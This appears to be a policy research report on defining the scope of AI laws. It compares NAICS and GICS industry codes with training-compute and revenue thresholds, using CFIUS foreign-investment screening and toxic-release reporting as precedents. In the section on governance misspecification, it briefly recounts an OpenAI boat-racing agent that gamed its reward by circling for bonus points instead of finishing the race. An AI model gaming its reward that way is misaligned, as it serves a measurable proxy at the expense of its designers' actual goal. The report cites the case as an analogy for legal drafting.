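# Scoping AI regulation: industry classification codes compared with training compute and other technical thresholds

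## What must a definition of regulated AI activity get right?

Every law on artificial intelligence needs a scope rule, which states whom or what the law covers. A legislature that wants AI developers to publish safety plans might cover "software publishers", a category in the official system that North American statistical agencies use to sort business locations by their main activity. Alternatively, it might cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The software publisher rule would cover a two-person firm that sells bookkeeping software, and it could miss a laboratory that the agencies classify under scientific research. The operations threshold would exclude the bookkeeping firm and cover the laboratory once its training runs grew large enough, though somebody would have to count the operations.

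An operation here is a floating-point operation (FLOP), meaning one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers against example data. The model's training compute is the total number of operations this takes. A computer that performs a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to perform 10^26.

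Scope rules can apply to an industry, a model, a capability, a company or some combination of these. A law that covers an industry, such as software publishers, can cite its industry classification code, the number that the statistical system gives to that type of activity. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training applies to a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, explains that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, used such a threshold to decide which developers had to report to the government. The order also described models by their capabilities, such as making it much easier for non-experts to produce biological weapons. California's SB 53 of 2025 adds a revenue test for companies. It defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier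 developer that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million the year before, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

Industry, operations and revenue are proxies for danger that are easier to check than danger itself. Training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A proxy can be over-inclusive, covering cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to cover. Nevada's first driverless-car law, passed in 2011, defined its subject so loosely that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal and replace it. A proxy can also be under-inclusive, leaving out cases that the purpose does give reason to cover. *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) criticizes compute rules for missing small models used in sensitive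 settings. Under-inclusion can also result from deliberate evasion. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to fit the rules and sold the modified versions there.

A definition can be useful even if it fits its purpose imperfectly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a LawAI article, uses an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. Some people drive safely at 60 miles an hour and others dangerously at 50, but a limit of 55 is still a better rule than "drive safely" because drivers and police can apply it consistently.

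### Six requirements that pull against each other

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) listed the requirements for a legal definition and traced each one to EU or US law or to good drafting practice.

| Requirement | What it demands | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | Leave out cases that the law's objective gives no need to regulate | Proportionality |
| Not under-inclusive | Take in the cases that the objective does cover | Effectiveness |
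| Precise | Make it possible to tell clearly whether a case falls inside | Legal certainty (EU), vagueness doctrine (US) |
| Understandable | Let people without expert knowledge apply it, at least in principle | Legal certainty, vagueness doctrine |
| Practicable | Let people decide with little effort, from information they typically have | Good legislative practice |
| Flexible | Accommodate technical progress | Good legislative practice |

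The items do not carry equal legal weight. A court can strike down a statute that is too vague, and EU law forbids measures that go further than their objective requires, but nobody can void a law merely because it is inflexible or misses a few cases. Cautious drafters therefore have a reason to write narrow, exact definitions, which are the most likely to become outdated.

Precision and flexibility are the requirements that most often conflict. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 Wayne Law Review article, Weitzel imagines a law on abusive images that defines AI by generative adversarial networks, a common method of making synthetic images in 2018. By 2024 the most common method was diffusion, which the law would not cover. Schuett notes that broader wording about techniques would last longer but be less precise.

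Over- and under-inclusion trade off in a similar way. A law that names a single training technique will miss risks that arise from others, while a law that lists many techniques will cover game-playing programs that need no regulation. Schuett proposes combining elements, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that are used by police and based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Each added element excludes cases the law has no reason to cover, but it also gives vendors another way to avoid the rule. A company that trained the same police system by some other method would be exempt, even though the risk would be unchanged.

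No wording satisfies all six requirements, so a drafter has to choose which mistake to risk. Weitzel would make that choice field by field. For autonomous weapons, Weitzel prefers an over-inclusive definition, because the worst outcome is a developer engineering around the rule. For telemarketing, Weitzel leans toward an under-inclusive one, because a few unwanted sales calls do less damage than imposing compliance costs on every phone app maker.

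### Why "artificial intelligence" makes a poor boundary

Schuett tested well-known definitions of artificial intelligence, the obvious basis for an AI law's scope, against the six requirements. The definitions came from computer scientists, legal scholars and governments. He found them over-inclusive and vague, and some were also under-inclusive. Whether they were understandable and practicable was debatable. They clearly met only the flexibility requirement, because a definition such as "machines that do what would require intelligence in a person" rules out so little that it can last for decades.

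Weitzel surveyed 100 laws, strategies and agreements from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies and coded their definitions of AI word by word. Thirty-two of the documents contain no definition. Among the other 68, the most common element is autonomy or decision-making, which appears in 54, while 31 rely on inference or reasoning. A quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions broad enough to include a basic calculator.

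A calculator can count as AI because each element of a definition, taken alone, excludes almost nothing. Some definitions require an "engineered" system, and a calculator is one. In AI research, to infer is to apply a model to known facts and derive new ones, and the model can be as small as a chart for converting cups to litres. The EU's AI Act, whose definition is the most widely used in the survey, combines several such elements: a machine-based system, with some level of autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or content. Weitzel applies this definition to Microsoft Word, which qualifies as AI because it runs on a machine, corrects phrases without asking, and predicts the end of a sentence as the user types. The definition also mentions adaptiveness, but as an optional feature.

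Weitzel concedes that the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, would probably exclude a pocket calculator. Under the recitals, inference also goes beyond "basic data processing". Weitzel replies that even the largest language model is just a large amount of basic data processing, because Alan Turing proved that a machine that only reads and rewrites symbols on a tape can carry out any computation. This argument proves too much, since all computation may reduce to simple steps and a court could still tell a program whose rules a person wrote from one that derived its rules from data.

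The survey is also not comprehensive. Some of the documents that lack a definition, such as the Bletchley Declaration that governments issued at a 2023 AI safety summit, are statements of intent, where the omission matters little. The calculator finding holds up better, because loose wording can spread from one law to another. *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislative staff (Cavello, Garcia and Tursman, 2026), reports that drafters often reuse definitions, whole or with light changes, in laws with very different goals.

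According to the handbook, such laws remain workable because of their companion terms, such as "developer", "high-risk system" or "consequential decision", which often determine who is covered. SB 53, for example, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs. Microsoft Word would also meet this definition, but this matters little because the Act's duties fall on developers of "frontier" models, which the Act identifies by a high compute threshold.

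For Weitzel, another advantage of numerical thresholds is that they apply to models. Most AI definitions apply to "systems", and none of the surveyed documents defines where a system ends. Suppose an app that hires outdoor workers, a high-risk use under the EU Act, relies on a weather app to work out how many people to hire. It would be unclear whether the weather app is part of a high-risk AI system. A model's boundaries are easier to identify because it is a particular set of learned numerical weights.

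Some laws need no definition of AI. According to the handbook, discrimination, deceptive practices and unsafe products predate AI, and a statute can prohibit them whatever tool the offender uses. This approach suits harms that legislators can already describe, but it is less useful when they want to learn about a powerful model before it has hurt anyone.

### When a proxy stops tracking its target

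A proxy that fits a law's purpose well when the law passes may fit it badly five years later. The LawAI article calls this the governance misspecification problem, after a term from AI safety research. AI designers often cannot specify exactly what they want, so they give the system a goal that is easy to measure. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by finishing the course quickly. The agent scored more by driving in tight circles to collect the same bonuses repeatedly. In a law, the purpose corresponds to winning the race and the statutory proxy to the points. A rule is misspecified when its effects, as courts and agencies apply it, no longer serve its purpose.

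American export controls on supercomputers relied on a technical threshold that had to be raised repeatedly. The controls were meant to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. The government measured power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and from 1991 it defined a supercomputer as any machine that could exceed 195 MTOPS. The threshold worked at first. Then foreign manufacturers' commercial computers became faster, and the controls began to stop American firms from selling machines that buyers could get elsewhere. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, then moved it three times in 2000, finishing at 85,000, more than 400 times the 1991 figure.

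These revisions all updated the limit, but by the late 1990s the metric itself was outdated. MTOPS rated computers one at a time, and engineers had learned to link large numbers of ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Anyone with enough machines below the limit could therefore build a system above it, and no change to the limit could fix that. The government still kept the metric until 2006. By the article's count, the controls spent nearly seven years without any significant relation to their purpose.

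Both the number and the metric in a training compute threshold can become outdated. The number becomes outdated because computing gets cheaper, which pushes more models over a fixed threshold, and because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations and so stay under it. The metric could become outdated because of two developments that LawAI lists in its comments on the draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The other is the growing use of computation after training, while a model works on an answer. A count of training operations excludes this later computation. LawAI concludes that a law must set some threshold, that any threshold will become obsolete, and that ease of updating should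 therefore be a core part of the design.

The misspecification article also recommends other safeguards: fewer proxies, a statement of purpose in the law to help judges interpret its terms, and regular reviews. There is little evidence for them. Almost nobody has measured whether purpose clauses work, and agencies often treat compulsory reviews as a formality. Fast updating has worked better, at least in one case. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department responded to Nvidia's modified chips with a rule against selling them in China, waived the usual 30-day wait, and put the rule into force in less than a week.

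How freely a US agency can make such changes depends on what Congress has told it to do. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Cavello and colleagues conclude in their handbook that Congress can no longer leave definitions to agencies and must get them right in the statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reads the decision more narrowly, and more convincingly, as still allowing an agency to define a term when Congress expressly directs it to. The agency's power then depends on how that instruction is worded. SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the number of operations in its definition but change nothing else there. An agency with that kind of power over the export controls could have raised the MTOPS threshold every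 month without solving the problem of clusters.

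## How do industry classification codes work, and where do AI companies fall in them?

A legislature that used industry codes would not have to define AI, because each code already has a written definition. The United States, Canada and Mexico use the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which they first released in 1997 and revise every five years.

### From two digits to six

A full NAICS code has six digits, which run from the broadest category to the narrowest. *Statistical Policy Directive No. 8 North American Industry Classification System (NAICS)* (2024), a notice in which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asked for ideas for the next edition of NAICS, gives the number of categories at each level. The last column uses software publishing as an example.

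| Digits | Level | Categories in the 2022 US edition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Sector | 20 | 51, Information |
| 3 | Subsector | 96 | 513, Publishing |
| 4 | Industry group | 308 | 5132, Software publishers |
| 5 | NAICS industry | 689 | 51321, Software publishers |
| 6 | National industry | 1,012 | 513210, Software publishers |

The three countries try to keep their figures comparable down to the fifth digit. The sixth digit is for national detail, and a zero there, as in 513210, means the country has not divided the category further. Each country maintains its own version of the system, as Statistics Canada's *What We Heard Report* explains.

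NAICS groups businesses by how they produce things. In OMB's example, a doctor's office, a hospital and a walk-in clinic can all give flu shots, but they belong to three different industries. Counting flu shots requires a companion system, the North American Product Classification System (NAPCS), which sorts goods and services by what buyers want. An AI model is a product, so a bank that trains its own fraud-detection model is still classified as a bank in NAICS.

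Each establishment, usually a single physical location such as a factory, shop or office, receives its own code. The Census Bureau (2024) gives the example of a hotel with a restaurant inside it. If the two operate separately, each is an establishment with its own code, 721110 for the hotel and 722511 for the restaurant. If they operate as one, they share the code of the primary activity. Ideally, that is the activity with the largest share of production costs and capital investment, but agencies often have to use revenue, shipments or employment instead. The Census Bureau often uses revenue, so a hotel that earns more from rooms than from meals gets the hotel code.

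Revisions fall in years ending in 2 and 7. They can change an industry's code even when the industry stays the same. Software publishers, for example, were 511210 until the 2022 edition moved them to 513210. Agencies then take years to adopt the new codes. The Census Bureau plans to finish moving most of its economic programs from the 2017 codes to the 2022 codes by the end of 2027, almost a year after the 2027 edition is due. A law that cites a code therefore has to specify the edition.

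NAICS replaced the Standard Industrial Classification (SIC), an American system with four-digit codes that the Securities and Exchange Commission still uses to sort the companies that file with it. The two systems classify a company's support sites differently. Under SIC, a carmaker's research laboratory took the code of the car factories it served, while under NAICS it takes a research code. The United Nations publishes the International Standard Industrial Classification (ISIC), now in its fifth revision, and the EU's system, NACE, is a more detailed version of it. OMB aims for compatibility between NAICS and ISIC only at the two-digit level, so a law written around six-digit NAICS codes would need redrafting before countries outside North America could adopt it.

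### Who decides which code a business carries

A business's industry code can come from several sources. A firm picks a code when it files its tax return, and the Social Security Administration assigns one to a new business. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) each keep their own register of businesses. The Census Bureau draws on its own surveys and on the other agencies' records. When a single-location business has a missing or partial code, the Census Bureau generally prefers the BLS code to those from tax or Social Security files.

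The two registers often disagree because the agencies look at different evidence. The Census Bureau mostly looks at output, meaning sales, receipts and shipments, while BLS looks at what kind of work the employees do. The Census Bureau may classify an online retailer with a warehouse as a retailer, and BLS may classify it as a warehouse because more of its employees move boxes than sell goods. The Census Bureau can link 5.1 million single-location establishments to a BLS record. It uses the BLS code for 2.4 million of them, and the two codes match for another 1.6 million. It reports no match for the remaining 1.1 million or so, roughly a fifth of the total.

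Agencies disagree about how to classify chip designers, which is particularly relevant to AI. The Census Bureau counts an establishment as a semiconductor manufacturer only if it physically makes the chips and owns the materials. BLS and some other agencies also count establishments that own only the designs. An office that designs AI chips and pays a foreign factory to make them could therefore be a manufacturer in the BLS register but not in the Census Bureau's. The Census Bureau added questions to several economic censuses to sort out such cases, but respondents misread the questions, and the Bureau dropped them in 2022.

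Firms also make mistakes when they choose their own codes. Between October 2021 and February 2022, the Census Bureau tested a machine-learning tool called BEACON on a sample of 37,000 single-location establishments. Respondents typed a description of their business, BEACON returned a list of likely codes, and the respondent chose one. The Bureau checked about 7,000 answers from establishments for which it already had a code it considered reliable. The right code appeared on the list 90.1% of the time, and respondents picked it 83.7% of the time when it did, so 75.5% of the checked answers were correct. Single-location businesses are the easiest to classify, and these had little to gain from a wrong answer. A company whose legal duties depended on its code would have more reason to choose a convenient one.

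If two agencies assign a company different codes, no one can settle the disagreement for both. Even the Economic Classification Policy Committee, the interagency group that maintains NAICS, has no authority over how agencies apply it. An AI regulator also could not look up a company's code at the Census Bureau, because federal law keeps the Bureau's records on individual businesses confidential. The Bureau does not share its codes even with BLS. A regulator would have to accept the code each company reported, or assign codes itself and defend them in court.

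### The codes an AI developer might carry

NAICS has no industry for AI. Federal statisticians have mostly treated AI as a technology that firms in any industry may use. The Census Bureau added AI to its Annual Business Survey in 2019 (Potok 2024). The survey asks more than 300,000 firms about five technologies, including robotics and cloud computing. It can show how many hospitals or retailers use AI, but it does not identify the companies that build it. At least four existing NAICS codes could plausibly apply to those companies.

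| Code | Industry | Why an AI developer might fall there |
|---|---|---|
| 541715 | Research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, except nanotechnology and biotechnology | It experiments with new model designs and training methods |
| 513210 | Software publishers | It develops a product once and sells access to many customers |
| 541511 | Custom computer programming | It adapts models to the needs of particular clients |
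| 518210 | Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | It runs data centers and answers customers' requests on them |

The boundaries between these industries are unclear for some of the main activities of AI companies. Training a model could count as research or as developing a product that the company publishes. Selling access to a model over the internet resembles both publishing and hosting. The 2022 definition of subsector 518, reproduced in World of Taxonomy's *Computing Infrastructure Providers, Data Processing, Web Hosting, and Related Services*, includes web hosting "except software publishing", so whether selling access belongs there depends on what counts as publishing. The Census Bureau reports trouble classifying firms that publish software but also write it to order, design systems and supply infrastructure, especially when they leave their products off the form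 or lump them together.

Suppose a frontier developer has three sites. The figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible for a company that spends heavily on computing.

| Site | Likely code | Staff | Yearly costs and investment | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research office where staff design and train models | 541715 | 2,000 | $2 billion | None |
| Data center that runs them | 518210 | 150 | $12 billion | None |
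| Office that sells subscriptions | 513210 | 900 | $1 billion | $8 billion |

Because each establishment is coded separately, the company has three codes in two sectors. A law that covered "establishments in 541715" would apply to the research office but not to the building that holds the computers or the one that deals with the public. If the law covered "companies in 541715" instead, someone would have to decide whether one research office is enough to put the whole company under that code.

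If the company were coded as one firm, it would get a single code, which would depend on the measure used. It would be a computing infrastructure provider by costs and investment (the preferred measure in the NAICS manual), a software publisher by revenue, and a research organization by number of employees. All three are accepted ways to identify a firm's primary activity, so the same company with the same models could get any of the three codes.

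The company could also change its codes through ordinary business decisions. If it rented its computing from a cloud provider, the data center would be the provider's establishment, and the company would have none in 518. If it moved the sales staff into the research office and ran the two as one operation, all the revenue at that address would come from subscriptions. The Census Bureau would then probably code the whole site as software publishing, and the company would lose its research code.

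A single NAICS code can misrepresent a large company with varied activities, according to Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026), which recommends using the broader levels to classify whole companies. In August 2026, the US Small Business Administration proposed replacing six-digit codes with broader four- and five-digit ones in its definitions of a small business, partly because many firms fall between neighboring codes, as National Law Review's *SBA Proposal Set to Expand Small Business Eligibility* (2026) reported.

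Broader codes help less with AI because the four candidate codes belong to separate industry groups (5417, 5132, 5415 and 5182). Research and custom programming share a three-digit subsector, 541, which also contains law firms, accountants and veterinarians. Software publishing and computing infrastructure share only a two-digit sector, 51, which also contains newspapers, film studios and telephone companies. A law that cited both 541 and 51 would certainly cover the developer in the example, along with a great many firms that have nothing to do with AI.

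### A category for AI in the stock market

Investors have already run into the same problem with the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS), which sorts companies for stock indices and fund managers and gives each company one category according to its main business. MSCI and S&P Dow Jones Indices, the index firms that run it, opened a review in July 2026, ahead of the expected public listings of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their *Consultation on Potential Changes to the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS) Structure* (2026) identified three existing categories that partly fit such AI developers. Their subscription revenue resembles that of application software, other companies build on their models as they do on systems software, and customers reach the models through an online interface as they do with internet services. The firms proposed to put the developers in systems software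 and wait to see whether they needed their own category.

Investors' responses led to a faster change. On November 30, 2026, S&P Dow Jones Indices and MSCI announced a new sub-industry called Foundation Models & Platforms. It will take effect in early 2028, and until then foundation model developers will count as systems software (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2026). The same decision will move cryptocurrency miners out of application software, where GICS currently puts them.

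A law could in principle cite the new category, but it would be a poor scope rule. GICS covers companies with publicly traded shares, so a private laboratory would have no category. GICS also classifies each company by its main business. Google's parent, Alphabet, trains some of the most advanced models in the world, but it is grouped with interactive media companies because it earns most of its money from advertising. The index firms also depend on what companies choose to disclose. They considered separating AI chips from other chips but dropped the idea because Broadcom, AMD and Intel report mixed segments.

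### Why NAICS is unlikely to add a frontier AI code

A legislature could not get a better official code just by asking for one. In the December 2024 notice, OMB wrote that the needs of agencies and private users who apply NAICS for regulation, taxation or administration "play no role in its development or revision". Statistics Canada holds such users responsible for their own use of the system. On that principle, its latest revision rejected a proposal to update the transportation industries to suit a policy's reporting requirements. Neither an industry's visibility nor the number of people requesting a new code counts as a reason to create one.

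A request could still succeed on statistical grounds. OMB promises special attention to new industries and advanced technologies. There is also a close precedent, since NAICS already has separate codes for research in biotechnology and in nanotechnology, which is why the title of 541715 excludes them. An applicant has to show that the proposed industry's production process is clearly separable from those of other industries. Developers of frontier models could make a fair case, since few other businesses combine research staff with so much computing.

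The harder test is size. OMB requires an industry to have enough establishments for agencies to publish its figures without revealing the operations of individual firms. If an industry consisted of two companies, each could subtract its own sales from the published total and learn the other's. With five or six, one very large company could make good guesses about the rest, and agencies would have to withhold many of the figures the code was meant to provide. OMB notes that size is generally not a major concern for national figures, though it can be for state and county figures. But few proposed industries are as small as frontier AI, where only a handful of American companies train the most capable models.

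A wider category, such as "AI model development", could pass this test because many more firms would belong to it, but that would also make it less useful for setting a law's scope. A law on catastrophic risk that cited it would cover the developers the legislature had in mind, but also a startup that trains a model to recognize plant diseases. Confidentiality therefore pushes statisticians toward categories that are too broad for a law on frontier AI. GICS could create its category because listed companies already publish their accounts.

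OMB also prefers to handle some requests through product codes instead of new industries. That would suit AI, because a product code could count sales of model access whether the seller was a software publisher, a cloud provider or a research laboratory. But the code would measure an activity, and a business can sell many products without any of them determining its industry.

The 2027 NAICS revision seems to leave AI companies where they are. Census Bureau's *NAICS Update Process Fact Sheet* had scheduled the US recommendations for October 2025. Cleanfax's *Industry Leaders Urge Federal Recognition of Emergency Restoration Services* (2026) reported that they came out on July 13, 2026, with comments open until August 12 in docket USBC-2026-0133. The most useful guide to the proposed changes is a campaign page against them, U.S. Women's Chamber of Commerce's *Take Action*, which lists the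 industries that the committee wants to merge or split. The list includes several kinds of computer manufacturing and office furniture, but none of the four codes in the table of AI candidates.

The Chamber's list covers only mergers and splits, so the committee may have reworded a definition without changing its code. In July 2026 the Center for Business and Public Policy commented on the proposal, asking for a separate category for large-scale computing infrastructure and for clarity on where AI model development belongs, according to Targeted News Service. This suggests that the proposal had settled neither point.

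OMB makes the final decision. In the previous cycle, the committee published its recommendations in July 2021, and OMB accepted them that December in its *Notice of NAICS 2022 Final Decisions*. For this cycle, OMB planned to publish the new edition during 2026 and post it on the Census Bureau's website in January 2027. If OMB adopts this cycle's July recommendations without adding anything on AI, the next regular opportunity to add it will be the 2032 edition.

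During Canada's consultation, a participant called for a review of subsector 518 because data centers were changing quickly and becoming more important to AI and cloud computing. Statistics Canada reported in spring 2026 that the three countries had not discussed the subject at their joint meetings and that research on the Canadian case was only beginning. With little time left, it deferred the review to the next revision. The current revision does add industries for electric vehicle batteries and short-term rentals, so the system can respond to new kinds of business once statisticians have worked out how to define them.

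For AI, that work may take until the 2030s, and a statute that relied on codes before then would have to use the existing ones. Executive Order 14110, SB 53 and the EU's AI Act all define their scope in other ways. Governments have relied on industry codes in other fields, such as small-business contracting, and the evidence on how codes work for setting a rule's scope comes from those fields.

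## What happened when other laws were scoped by industry code?

The closest precedent for an AI law that cites industry codes is the screening of foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. On November 10, 2018, it began requiring some investors to notify it in advance, and it used 27 NAICS codes to decide which ones. It dropped the codes on October 15, 2020.

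### Foreign investment

Before 2018, notifying CFIUS was largely voluntary, and the committee could review only deals that might give a foreigner control of a business. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), passed in August 2018, extended the committee's powers to some smaller stakes and let it require notice. Most of the new powers could be delayed up to 18 months, but the law allowed pilot programs in the meantime. The Treasury Department's *Determination and Temporary Provisions Pertaining to a Pilot Program* (2018) set one up within two months. Treasury took comments only after publishing the rule, arguing that a delay would give hostile investors time to buy into sensitive firms.

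The program covered businesses that met both a technology condition and an industry condition. To meet the technology condition, a business had to produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop a "critical technology". Treasury based its definition of that term mostly on existing export controls, so it included weapons, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens and many goods with both civilian and military uses. It also included "emerging and foundational technologies", which the Commerce Department had yet to name. To meet the industry condition, the business had to use the technology in its own activity in one of the 27 industries, or have designed it specifically for use in one of them.

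A foreign investor had to file before taking control of such a business, or before buying any stake, however small, that came with a board seat, a right to observe the board, access to unpublished technical information or a say in decisions about the technology. In one of Treasury's examples, a foreign company buys 4% of a manufacturer and gets the right to observe its board meetings. The parties would have to send CFIUS a short declaration, normally at least 45 days before closing. Jalinous, Mildorf and colleagues (2018), in *CFIUS*, a briefing from the law firm White & Case, warned that failing to file could bring a fine as large as the value of the deal.

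The 27 industries included guided missiles, aircraft engines, nuclear power and semiconductors, along with ball bearings, petrochemicals, batteries and primary aluminum. Treasury said it had limited the list to industries where foreign investment posed an immediate threat to America's technological lead. Akin Gump's *Treasury Proposes CFIUS Mandatory Filing Based on Export Licensing* reported a common understanding that the list followed Made in China 2025, the Chinese government's plan for developing its advanced industries. Crowell & Moring's *Made in China 2025 Sectors Covered by Interim CFIUS Reg* matched the codes to the plan's sectors one by one. Jalinous and colleagues thought the list was probably a substitute for limits on Chinese investment that the U.S. government had considered earlier that year and then deferred.

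If the lawyers were right, the codes were a poor proxy for the investor's country. The program applied to foreign investors from every country because Treasury believed that some were hiding behind companies in other jurisdictions. A Canadian company that wanted a board observer seat at an American bearing maker with export-controlled technology had to file, just as a Chinese company did. The program was therefore over-inclusive mostly in the investors it covered. It did not cover investments in ordinary bearing makers, since they had no critical technology.

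The list would have covered few AI developers, because it included none of the four codes they might plausibly carry. It included research in nanotechnology and biotechnology but left out 541715, the code for most other scientific research. It would have covered an AI laboratory with export-controlled software only if the laboratory had a connection to a listed industry, for example by designing the software specifically for aircraft makers.

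During the pilot, CFIUS gained power over non-controlling stakes only in critical-technology businesses in the 27 industries. If a foreign company took a board seat at a critical-technology firm in any other industry, without gaining control, the committee could not review the deal. That gap closed on February 13, 2020, when FIRRMA's wider powers took effect, and from then on the industry codes determined only who had to file.

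### How firms found their codes

Treasury gave firms little help with the industry condition. Under the Treasury Department's *FAQs on FIRRMA Critical Technology Pilot Program* (2018), a business first checks whether anything it makes, designs or tests meets the definition of critical technology, then whether it uses any of those items in a listed industry, and then whether it designed any of them for one. The document only links to the Census Bureau's website for help finding the right code.

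No agency assigns each firm a single official code, so firms had to work out their own. Mondaq's *CFIUS Meets NAICS* (2018) recommended searching the Census site by keyword and reading the cross-references in the NAICS manual, which point to neighboring industries. A firm also had to know its customers' codes, because a supplier outside the 27 industries could still be covered if it had designed a critical technology for a customer inside them. The article advised suppliers to ask their customers for codes, and investors to ask about the codes of a target's customers.

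The pilot exposed other problems. According to a 2020 law firm post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, CFIUS often asked for a company's "primary" code, which might miss part of what the company did, and many companies had never had to think about codes before. JD Supra's *Proposed Changes To CFIUS Mandatory Filing Requirements* adds that some businesses did not clearly fit any code. Mondaq's *Proposed Rule Would Broaden CFIUS Mandatory Notification Requirements* notes that it was unclear whether a company could have more than one.

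The list included semiconductor manufacturing, so the statistical agencies' disagreement over chip designers could affect whether those firms were covered. A design firm outside that code might still have been covered if it designed its chips specifically for another listed industry, such as computer manufacturing.

Firms had some freedom in choosing their industry codes. Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS Says Farewell to NAICS, Hello to Export Licensing in Mandatory Declarations* (2020) called the codes broad, said that applying them required a subjective judgment "susceptible to manipulation", and reported that both industry and government were concerned about this. It gave no example of a company that had picked a convenient code, and the rule's wording left less room for that than the article suggested. The industry condition depended on a business's activity, so a bearing maker could dispute how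 its activity was classified but could not avoid the condition by listing itself as a wholesaler.

The heavy penalty also led parties to file in doubtful cases. Dechert's *CFIUS Publishes Proposed Rule to Change Mandatory Declaration Requirements* described an "avalanche" of mandatory declarations. The Blue Sky post cites estimates that CFIUS cleared only about 10% of them within its 30-day review period, and CFIUS often asked the parties to start again with a full notice. The low clearance rate is weak evidence against the codes, since the committee was short of time and every case involved sensitive technology.

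### What replaced the codes

In January 2020, before the pilot had ended, the Treasury Department kept the industry-code condition in its permanent regulations but said it expected to replace it with a condition based on export licensing. Some commenters had asked for exemptions for whole sectors, such as biotechnology, or for certain kinds of technology or investor. Treasury exempted some investors from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, companies already under a government agreement to limit foreign influence, some encryption products, and funds run by Americans. It declined to create a waiver for "trusted investors" until it had more data.

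Treasury published the formal proposal in the Federal Register (2020) that May, attributing the change to public comments, more than a year of reviewing mandatory declarations, and other national security considerations. Its main argument was that export controls are already based on national security analysis and take account of the item, the recipient and the country, none of which an industry code captures.

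The new condition depends on whether the American business would need a US government authorization to export its critical technology to the investor under the rules of the State, Commerce or Energy departments or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The parties must also check this for anyone who holds 25% or more of the investor's voting rights.

| | With the codes | From October 15, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
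| Technology | On the critical technology list | Same list |
| Further condition | Used in, or designed for, one of 27 industries | Would need a US authorization to export to the investor or its major owners |
| Investor's country | Irrelevant until three countries won exemptions in 2020 | Often decides the answer |
| Source of the classification | The firm's reading of NAICS | Export rules, with agencies that can rule on some items |

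Suppose an American company makes a sensor that it needs a license to export to China but not to Canada. A Canadian company could take a seat on its board without declaring the deal, but a Chinese company would have to declare it. If a Chinese company held 30% of the Canadian one, the Canadian company would have to declare the deal too.

The Treasury Department's final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), reports that commenters mostly supported the proposal. One wanted to raise the ownership threshold from 25% to 50%. Treasury refused because an owner with less than half the votes can still have significant influence. Another pointed out that export controls can change suddenly, so a deal might come to require a filing between signing and closing. Treasury agreed to use the list of critical technologies as it stood at an earlier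 point, such as the date of a binding agreement.

Others asked when an encryption product qualifies for the filing exemption. Even without the industry codes, a company's own classification is still enough for some products, now under the export rules. For more sensitive products, the company must submit a request to the Commerce Department and wait 30 days. A company with an interest in avoiding CFIUS can still misclassify an item, but the rules are now detailed and an agency enforces them for other reasons.

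Morgan Lewis concluded that, after the change, critical-technology firms in any industry could trigger a filing, but investors from countries that face few export controls would file less often. Dechert described the overall effect as narrowing the rule. Both firms wrote before the rule took effect, so these were predictions. An investor that did not want control could still avoid filing by giving up its board seat and its access to technical information. Morgan Lewis called this a popular technique before the change and expected it to remain one.

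Treasury lost little by dropping the codes, because every business already had to check its products against the export control lists to find out whether it had a critical technology. The industry condition had only added a harder question. An AI law could use export lists in the same way for advanced chips, but most AI models have no such classification.

The new condition also covers only technologies that the government has already listed. When the Blue Sky post appeared in 2020, the Commerce Department had not yet published its list of emerging technologies, which observers expected to include some kinds of AI. Industry codes alone would have covered a new technology as soon as a firm in a listed industry developed it, but Treasury had paired the codes with the same technology list. The think tank ITIF complains in its *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known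 Investor Program* (2026) that the committee pays too little attention to foreign purchases in "dual-use and enabling" industries. That criticism is about the whole CFIUS system, but it suggests why an industry-based approach still has appeal.

### Toxic chemicals

Codes have lasted much longer in the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of the toxic chemicals that American facilities release or otherwise manage as waste. Congress created it in the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. A facility has to report each year if it is in a listed industry, has the equivalent of ten or more full-time employees, and exceeds an annual quantity of at least one listed chemical.

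| Chemical | Quantity that triggers a report |
|---|---|
| Most listed chemicals | More than 25,000 pounds manufactured or processed, or more than 10,000 pounds used in some other way |
| Lead; certain PFAS ("forever chemicals") | More than 100 pounds |
| Mercury | More than 10 pounds |
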